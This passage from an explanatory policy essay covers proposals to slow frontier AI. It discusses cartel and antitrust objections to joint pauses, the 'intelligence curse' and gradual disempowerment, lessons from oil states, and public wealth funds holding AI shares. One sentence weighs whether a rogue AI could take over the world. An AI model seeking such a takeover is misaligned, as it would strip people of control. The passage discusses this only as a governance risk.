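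The cartel charge also rests on the rules' effect on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no agency can recall them, nobody can enforce a waiting period on the people who download them, and anyone can train the safeguards away. A standard that demands strong protection against misuse could therefore amount to a ban on open-weight models near the frontier. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, said after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. The leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to want such a ban, although the danger of an irreversible release would exist even if they did not.

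Critics also object to ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. According to The American Conservative, METR says that it takes no money from AI companies but receives some from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei. The magazine also says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Both funding claims come from a hostile opinion article, and only grant records and the contract could settle them.

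If the claims are true, the Accenture contract is the greater worry, because a firm that expects $1 billion from the company it inspects has a direct reason to please it. Ordinary financial auditing has the same weakness. METR's alleged tie is through a shared funder and a marriage, and in August METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an important threshold. The cartel charge, however, mainly concerns rivals. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic does limited harm to competition while it inspects Anthropic. If the law also had that evaluator inspect a competitor and help decide whether it could train its next model, the tie could determine who stays in the market.

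### The licensing dispute of 2023

The first proposals to license AI drew similar accusations. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses. In a blog post that month, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that companies and open-source projects below a significant level of capability should be exempt from such requirements. Vox's *Can you safely build something that may kill you?* describes the post as a balancing act, written when many in Silicon Valley feared that vague talk of doom would stifle useful technology. In October Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

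Congress passed no licensing law, and OpenAI became less keen on regulation. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in July 2026 it still preferred independent industry bodies to direct state control of models. A company that wanted to use licences to keep out competitors would probably have kept asking for them. But OpenAI had supported rules when it was the one describing them, and it resisted a strict bill that a legislator had drafted.

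The conservative columnist Timothy Carney makes a distinction that fits this pattern, between industries that capture rules and industries that write them. In capture, the public sets up a regulator to restrain an industry, and the industry later takes it over. An industry that writes the rules doesn't need to take anything over. Carpenter and Moss's test looks for a shift away from the public interest, so it is awkward to apply when no earlier rule exists. Amodei has published an outline that no legislator has yet adopted, so researchers will at least be able to compare it with the eventual bill.

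### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company that slows down alone does not break it. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, even in the hope of hurting rivals, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning since 1961. If Congress then imposes a waiting period, companies that obey it are not colluding.

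The legal problem with Amodei's September plan is its second step, in which the companies agree among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The burden of proof would depend on how the court classified the agreement.

If the court saw a bare limit on output, the agreement would be illegal in itself, and the government or a private plaintiff would only have to prove that it existed. Otherwise the court would apply what lawyers call the rule of reason:

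1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by keeping better models from customers.
2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved that benefit with a milder restriction.

Safety is an awkward defence at the second stage. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected it in a case against a professional society of engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful must take the argument to Congress. Laboratories that defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

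Competitors have also abused cooperation on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel companies had argued that a competing product, plastic conduit, was a fire hazard. They packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 recruits, who helped vote down plastic conduit by 394 to 390.

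The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it spares ventures that notify the government from the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight describes this antitrust protection as only partial. A joint laboratory that studied deceptive models would fit the act well, but an agreement to delay training would not, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' own research.

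Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law either. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case against oil companies, that the government's tacit approval did not excuse price-fixing. The White House Accord therefore could not shield a private agreement on the pace of AI development. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but that does not bind states, private plaintiffs or European competition authorities.

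Infobae, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI asked legislators whether a coordinated pause would be illegal, and it had reason to ask. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wanted a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits. The effect would depend on what the waiver covered. A waiver for sharing test results and reports of dangerous incidents would do customers little harm. A waiver for agreeing on the pace of training would let a few companies decide how quickly everyone else gets better technology, without the vote in Congress that a statutory speed limit requires.

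### How well the replies hold up

The most common defence is that size thresholds spare newcomers. This is a good argument for small firms, since Amodei's principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, and a video start-up such as Argil would probably never come close. But it does little for the companies most likely to threaten Anthropic and OpenAI, which do come close. As under the EU's systemic-risk rules, a challenger would have to pay in full for testing, security and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor.

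Supporters also say that a company seeking profit would not delay its own products. Anthropic's delays of Mythos and of its next model support this, since it lost part of its lead while rivals kept working. This argument is much weaker for a slowdown that binds everyone, because a leader that waits alongside its competitors keeps its customers and saves money. Even then, the effect on market shares depends on how the rule is designed. If the waiting period applied only to models that push past the existing frontier, a laboratory in second place could continue at full speed until it caught up, and the rule would narrow the gap. If it applied to every model near the frontier, it could keep the leading companies in their current order.

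Amodei's outline asks for a federal floor on AI rules rather than the ceiling that opponents of state AI laws wanted. It would also keep companies liable even when they comply, although companies like compliance to protect them from lawsuits. An industry would not normally ask for either provision, which counts against the idea that the outline is merely self-serving, though the provisions place little burden on Anthropic until a bill includes them.

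The motives of a rule's backers do not settle whether the rule is good. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with Stigler's theory that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. But a rule that profits Anthropic may still prevent a catastrophe. In Yandle's example, bootleggers profited from Sunday bans on alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds. Altman conceded in July that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for control by a narrow group of companies.

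Other critics think the plan would restrain the leaders too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but objects that the industry cannot police itself, least of all under the company that is winning. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because government penalties back them. Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection, since the authorities it proposes could block a model.

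Evaluators' access is another weak point. The blogger thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have admitted evaluators but have not given them everything an employee would see, because they also want to protect trade secrets. A limit on the pace of development is hard to check from outside the laboratories. The New Indian Express compares it with the test-ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but nobody has arranged to place evaluators inside Chinese companies.

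Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI in line with human aims but ignores the same problem in the officials who could shut it down. An agency that could stop any leading company's training would have more everyday power than the Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, who could act only when a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's answer is that the authorities would follow clear procedures. To prevent political misuse, those procedures would need at least a published reason, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court.

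### Facts that would tell a safety rule from a moat

A finished bill, and the first years under it, would provide better evidence than anyone's motives.

| What to look at | Sign of a safety rule | Sign of a moat |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer whose models reach a tested level of ability | New developers only, with exemptions for models already on sale |
| The waiting period | It binds the most capable models first | It binds followers whose models are weaker than those already available |
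| The evaluators | A public body chooses and pays them | The leading companies choose or pay them, and they also inspect rivals |
| Open-weight models | Limits follow from tests of what a model can do | A ban applies whatever the tests show |
| The market afterwards | The leaders' advantage shrinks and prices keep falling | Profit margins rise and nobody new reaches the frontier |

The last row needs careful interpretation because few newcomers could afford frontier training even before any of these rules. Researchers would have to compare market entry before and after the law, or compare frontier models with weaker ones that the law does not cover. They could also track how companies use the money that a delay saves. If the leading companies spend it on safety research, the slowdown is doing what its supporters promise. Anthropic says it has already moved dozens of engineers to such work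 and is preparing to move more than 100 others. If training budgets fall and the savings go to shareholders, the cartel charge becomes much more plausible.

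## The "intelligence curse": whether rules last once the powerful no longer need workers

The proposals to slow frontier AI development, like the AI Act and the American bills, assume that governments will keep wanting to protect the public from AI companies. Drago and Laine (2025) doubt this in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need their labor, and that AI could end that need. A government could then repeal its rules, or stop enforcing them, and lose little by doing so.

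### Why states and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful organisations invest in people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting.
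2. Schools, roads, fair courts and free speech make people more productive, so a state that wants revenue has a reason to provide them.
3. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, states can live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and companies can earn profits without staff.
4. Spending on schools, wages and welfare then brings no return, so states and companies cut it.
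5. People without incomes cannot strike or pay for campaigns, so they lose the bargaining power that upheld their rights and the rules protecting them.

Automation would start at the bottom of large office-based firms. If an AI system can do a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs, the firm first hires fewer juniors, then lays some off, then does the same to their managers. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to cheaper rivals. Drago and Laine accept that unions, regulation and cautious managers could slow this down. They also accept that parents will still want human teachers, but they doubt anyone will pay for the schools.

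The argument is weakest in the fourth step, because votes can protect people who bring in no revenue. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on retired people, who do little paid work, because retired people vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Drago and Laine could reply that workers' taxes fund much of this spending, so it does not show what a country would do if nearly everyone had stopped working.

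In *The Intelligence Curse*, a shorter essay that preceded the series, Drago thought people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the curse. The series still calls for better laws, but warns that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". The curse could weaken institutions while people were still reforming them, either slowly, as wages shrink relative to profits, or suddenly, through a coup.

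Competition between states adds to the pressure, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine borrow an example from MacInnes and co-authors' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so a small class of warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield and society. Power spread out again later, when iron was common enough to arm whole armies. In both cases, a state that ignored the new weapons risked defeat, even if its people preferred the old order.

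### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument that does not require anyone to seek power. They think people keep large systems working for them in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems cannot run without them, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it. Kulveit and colleagues trace this dependence in three places:

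- **The economy.** Pay makes up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If the pay goes, people also lose most of their say over what companies produce.
- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep spreading it.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. A government that could do without them could ignore the public even if it still held elections.

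Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers would have more money to persuade both voters and officials.

People might not become poorer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In the extreme case, people could become unable to afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

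Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners of AI could lose control by handing decisions to systems that work too fast for them to follow. If so, a law that breaks up the owners' power would not be enough.

Both arguments assume that automation continues while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress by causing strikes, bank failures or a ban. A commenter on Drago's essay similarly argued that the public would react long before companies had replaced 40 per cent of workers. Drago and Laine answer that advanced AI would let a state detect nearly every threat to its power and use cheap drones against an uprising. But if unemployment came before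 these tools did, people could still force a change.

### What oil states show

Drago and Laine name the curse after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such resources instead of taxing its people's work. Like the rulers of a rentier state, the owners of AGI would have a large income that did not depend on the population.

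Oil income does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar natural resource income per person and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's ruler spent more because he faced a credible threat of revolt.

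Some people who use the analogy overlook this difference. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

The evidence on democracy is also disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can pay for larger security forces. And their citizens are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that have helped people elsewhere organise.

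Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil countries may have differed from others before they found oil, and that bad government can make a country look dependent on resources by holding back the rest of its economy. If two countries each earn $10 billion from oil, but the rest of the economy produces $10 billion in one and $190 billion in the other, oil makes up 50 per cent of the first economy and 5 per cent of the second. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

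Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the pattern had changed in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had kept. After that, they found, oil did hinder transitions to democracy. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the money. AI income would at first go to companies, so a government would have to be strong enough to tax them. It would then have the kind of income that made oil governments less dependent on their voters, so plans to put AI profits into a public fund could carry the same risk.

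Economic evidence suggests that institutions affect whether natural resources help or harm a country. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but finds the variation among them more interesting, since Nigeria and Venezuela did badly while Norway and Botswana did well. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, find that resources raise a country's income where its institutions reward production and lower it where they reward grabbing. They also consider whether resources make weak institutions worse, which would harm badly governed countries in a second way.

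When Norway found oil in 1969, it already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries in a very different position can easily copy Norway. Botswana's history suggests that a country with fewer advantages can still remain democratic after finding resource wealth. It was among the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, shortly before prospectors found its diamonds, and it has held multiparty elections ever since. One party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and handed over power. But Botswana still depends heavily on diamonds and has high unemployment, so its institutions have been less successful at sharing the wealth than at surviving it.

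A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, fits this pattern. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works like oil, today's established democracies may keep their elections and courts, while autocracies and weak democracies would suffer the worst effects.

The Norwegian case is less reassuring for AI than for oil. Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so it still needs taxpayers, and it also needs nurses, police officers and soldiers. AI could replace both the workers and the taxes they pay. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Even so, Norway's experience suggests that it is better to strengthen institutions before the money arrives than to try to repair them afterwards.

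### A model of automation and repression

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, turn the link between automation and political power into mathematics. In their model, workers live on wages, and capitalists own machines that can do any job. The workers may revolt and seize the capital, but each must decide whether to join without knowing exactly how strong the regime is. The chance that the regime survives is

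labour's share of income ÷ (β × capital's share of income),

where β measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If β is 3 and workers earn 60 per cent of income, the chance is 60 ÷ (3 × 40), or 50 per cent. If automation cuts their share to 40 per cent, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

Each firm ignores the danger of revolt that its own automation creates for the others. A state that acts for the capitalists can respond by limiting automation, taxing capital to fund services that workers would lose in a revolt, or repressing workers. As automation advances, preventing revolt takes more and more redistribution, while repression costs a fixed share of output. The state therefore comes to prefer repression as the capital stock grows, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In one numerical case, the state switches from redistribution to repression even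 though repression uses 65 per cent of output.

Democracy does not prevent this in the model. Workers vote for the highest tax the state can collect, and capitalists back a coup if a repressive regime would leave them richer. When the capital stock is very large, they do so if the tax rate exceeds 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R), where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that the repressive regime falls anyway. If χ is 5 per cent and repression costs 65 per cent of output, capitalists will accept taxes of up to 67 per cent. If repression costs only 20 per cent, their limit is 24 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance may make repression cheaper, which would lower the tax a democracy could collect without provoking a coup.

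This supports Drago and Laine's fear that laws sharing AI's gains may not last, but for a different reason. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, capitalists repress workers because they still fear them, whereas Drago and Laine expect rulers to stop needing or fearing workers. When the threat is very weak in the model, a little redistribution is enough to prevent revolt, so workers receive little in that case too.

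The model is a theory rather than a forecast, and it assumes that capitalists act together and can always carry out a coup if they pay for it. In practice, capitalists disagree with each other, and soldiers and judges may refuse to cooperate. Governments have also responded differently to workers who feared replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico's government repressed protests by miners, while the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

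Wage data are only weak evidence that a shift has begun. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated labour's share of non-farm business output at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, but the share had been falling since about 2000, long before companies could use AI to replace office workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue instead. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, that would be much stronger evidence than a small fall in labour's share.

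### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by changing the technology. Their plan has three parts.

**Avert catastrophes.** Governments would pay for defences against the worst misuse of AI, as the United States did for Covid vaccines. Companies that make DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would test wastewater for new diseases, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. Researchers would work on making AI systems do what people intend and on limiting the damage if they do not. These defences would save lives and give governments less reason to bring AI under central control.

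**Diffuse AI.** For as long as possible, developers would build tools that help people work instead of replacing them. A small firm could adapt a model with its own knowledge, for example, and keep the result. Open-weight models would hold prices down and let people use AI without a large company's permission. Later, when few people can compete with AI, each person would have agents that follow their goals and judgement and earn income for them. The state would tax these people, so it would still have a reason to care how they were doing.

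Drago and Laine want to democratise institutions through campaign finance reform, stricter anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. AI could also help citizens track which companies lobbied for a bill and what they asked for. As a precaution, governments would prepare ways to share AI's wealth, such as a public fund.

Each part of the plan depends on the others. Giving everyone powerful tools is dangerous without defences, and defences alone leave people without bargaining power. The other parts need better institutions to carry them out, but those institutions might not last if people lost their economic importance.

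The plan draws on *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The essay proposes d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. Drago and Laine also ask whether a technology keeps people economically useful. A better vaccine, for example, would fit Buterin's idea but do little for workers' bargaining power.

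Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies can choose which technologies to develop and that the choice often reflects the interests of those in power. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson distinguish five kinds of technical change and find that only the creation of new tasks clearly favours workers. Drago and Laine's advice to "augment" people is therefore too broad, because a tool that doubles an accountant's output may halve the number of accountants a firm needs, and one that lets beginners do expert work may lower experts' pay. Technology that creates new kinds of work is a safer choice for workers.

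New tasks may still not prevent repression. When Acemoglu and colleagues add new tasks to their model of revolt, firms invest too little in them, because each firm ignores the political calm that better-paid workers bring to other firms. A state acting for the capitalists can correct this underinvestment, but it still prefers repression at the same level of threat.

### Whether companies would build it

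The plan's biggest practical difficulty is that replacing workers is often more profitable than helping them. Suppose three analysts cost $50,000 a year each, and an AI tool that costs $10,000 a year per analyst makes each one 50 per cent more productive. Two analysts with the tool can do the same work for $120,000, which saves the firm $30,000. If AI can do the whole job for $10,000 per analyst replaced, replacing all three saves $120,000, so the firm will choose the tool only while AI does the whole job badly.

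*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for whole economies, where competition gives firms little incentive to choose technologies that complement workers. Acemoglu (2026), in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, calls for redirecting AI towards "pro-worker" uses, which implies that the market won't do this enough on its own.

Companies could not easily agree to hold back from automating either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose layoffs reduce the spending that other firms depend on. If ten equal firms share the same customers, a firm that lays off a worker saves the whole wage but loses only a tenth of the sales that the worker's spending supported. All ten may end up worse off, yet each gains by laying off more workers, even if the others hold back. Rivals also cannot see how much work a firm has automated, so they could not enforce an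 agreement. A tax on automation would apply to every firm, but a government might not keep it.

Drago and Laine reply that companies cannot yet automate everything. It is hard to train AI to do jobs with vague goals and much unwritten knowledge, so people who direct AI tools may remain the best option for at least a few years. Their example was Cursor, the fastest-growing AI start-up when they wrote, whose coding tool leaves the programmer in charge. But a start-up like Cursor relies heavily on models from larger AI companies, which can charge it more or sell a competing tool.

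Progress since then has shortened the period they were counting on. In April 2025 they cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. On that trend, they expected AI to need almost seven years, or about twelve doublings, before it could complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time for the same 80 per cent measure at 4.2 months. At that rate, twelve doublings take a little over four years, which moves the date from early 2032 to mid-2029.

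Drago and Laine pointed out that the measure covers clearly defined software tasks and is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on context. Faster progress would make their warning more urgent but their remedy less practical, because voters and legislators would have less time to act before companies could replace most workers.

### Whether spreading AI would end control over it

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Drago and Laine recommend several of the things that Barnett says could cause this loss. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI if they later decide that it has become too dangerous, but he does not ask them to halt it now.

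Barnett's plan limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, though people could go on using existing models. Governments would gather AI chips into data centres that they could monitor, track new chips as factories made them, and check that rival states were doing the same. This is possible because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of those chips, measured by performance, sit in a small number of large data centres. He therefore considers concentration in the chip industry an asset.

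The limit would work only if dangerous models took a lot of computing power to train. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53, an equally capable model three years later would need about 4 × 10^24 at the lower rate and about 5 × 10^20 at the higher rate.

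Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. A model may need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run, and its parameters fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips to stop people from using it. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

| | Drago and Laine | Barnett |
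|---|---|---|
| Chips | Make them cheap enough that every home could eventually have one | Keep them in large, monitored data centres and limit sales to small buyers |
| Open-weight models | Encourage them, to spread ability and hold down prices | Prevent the release of any that could lead to catastrophe |
| Training one model across many small sites | Encourage it, so that smaller groups can build models | Restrict research that advances it |
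| Cloud computing | Protect users' privacy when they rent computing | Make it the main way for small users to get access |

Drago and Laine answer that centralising AI to prevent a catastrophe is "the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse", because whoever controls AI that can replace workers also controls production, and so least needs everyone else. Their examples of centralisation include the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for a world body that could forbid the training of new models, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to move AI development into a government project. They compare these plans to the Soviet dictatorship, which communists justified as temporary. They also argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over the world if many people had capable AI of their own, unless it could improve itself extremely quickly.

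The Soviet comparison fits a single government project better than it fits Barnett's proposal. A government can track chips and limit the largest training runs without owning the models or deciding who may use them. But Barnett would also restrict AI research. His preference for cloud access would let a supplier, or a government pressuring the supplier, cut off anyone it disliked, a danger that people running open-weight models on their own chips at home don't face.

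Drago and Laine's plan works best if defences arrive before dangerous models become cheap. They agree that an AI-assisted pandemic would probably lead to the centralised control they fear, so publishing a dangerous model too early would defeat their purpose. One possible compromise is for developers to publish the weights of models that testers find safe and withhold those that could help someone build a biological weapon. But whoever ran the tests and set the limit would have some of the power that Drago and Laine want to spread.

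Both sides fear a step that nobody can undo. Barnett worries that people will copy a dangerous model so widely that it can't be recalled, while Drago and Laine worry that governments will keep emergency powers long after the emergency, as they often have. Barnett's proposal would be less dangerous if its controls on chips expired unless legislators voted to renew them, but Drago and Laine would have reason to doubt that frightened legislators would ever let them expire.

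## Public stakes in AI companies

Drago and Laine want governments to prepare ways of sharing AI's wealth before people lose their economic importance. The most direct way is for the public to own part of the AI companies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all supported some version of this. They disagreed about how much the public should own and whether it should have a vote.

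### The designs

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has the most detailed plan. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and fill it with shares in AI companies. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

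Each company would issue new shares until the fund held half of them. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so its existing owners would keep every share but own only half as much of the company. If the company later gave 10 new shares to employees, it would have to give the fund 10 more.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

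Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he could not support a 50 per cent stake but backed the general idea, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times, Altman proposed that every leading American developer give a 5 per cent stake to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the conversations very preliminary.

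OpenAI had suggested a broader fund in a paper in April. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes that paper as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the news site The Decoder, the paper warned that AI's gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Its Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and the rest of the economy and give every citizen a stake. Tech Policy Press complained that the mechanisms were vague.

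Trump has been even vaguer. In June he spoke of making the public a partner in AI companies, and in a later TIME interview he said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that "no formal fund exists" and that an executive order cannot create one, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

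The Windfall Clause is an older proposal that needs no government action. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they became enormous relative to world output. Supporters want companies to sign early because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits look unlikely.

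| Design | Public share | Source | Voting rights | Payout | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each covered company | New shares, as a tax | Full, through a commission that also picks directors | 5% of the fund's value a year | In Senate committee since June |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading developer | Gifts from the companies | Undecided | Dividends like Alaska's | Early talks; may need an act of Congress |
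| OpenAI's April paper | No figure | Vague | Undecided | A stake for every citizen, no rate | Policy paper |
| Trump's remarks | No figure | Possibly purchases, as at Intel | Undecided | A "partnership" with the public | Remarks only |
| Windfall Clause | A rising share of extreme profits | The company's own profits | None | Gifts for the common good | Voluntary proposal |

Sanders's bill is not close to passing. He was its only sponsor as of August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. But in a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to hand over half of their stock (Schena, 2026).

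### What the stakes would be worth

Steven Hill and John Menke, who advocate a much larger national fund, value a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, they assume that each year the government sells a tenth of the shares and the price rises by 10 per cent.

1. A tenth of the shares is worth $80 billion at the start.
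2. By the first sale, a year later, that tenth is worth 80 × 1.1, or $88 billion.
3. By the tenth sale it is worth 80 × 1.1^10, or about $207 billion.
4. The ten sales together bring in 80 × (1.1 + 1.1^2 + … + 1.1^10) = 80 × 17.53, or about $1.4 trillion.

That is roughly $410 a year for each of about 340 million people over ten years. If the shares rose by 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the total would be $1.06 trillion. The 10 per cent figure is the historical average for the whole American stock market before inflation, but six companies in one industry could do far better or worse.

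Selling everything also ends the income after ten years. If the fund instead sold 5 per cent of its shares each year, with the same growth it would pay out about $540 billion over the decade and still hold shares worth $1.24 trillion. Hill and Menke describe Altman's plan as a trust that pays out all its assets. That may be their own assumption, since the Financial Times reported that he had in mind a fund like Alaska's, which is permanent.

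Sanders's fund would be much larger. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, promises more than $1,000 a person to begin with, which 5 per cent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, would cover. The bill lets the fund make payments without selling shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies, some of which still lose money, would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

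If the fund sold shares instead, it would gradually lose its votes. Selling 5 per cent of its holding each year would reduce a 50 per cent stake to about 30 per cent after ten years.

### Money without control

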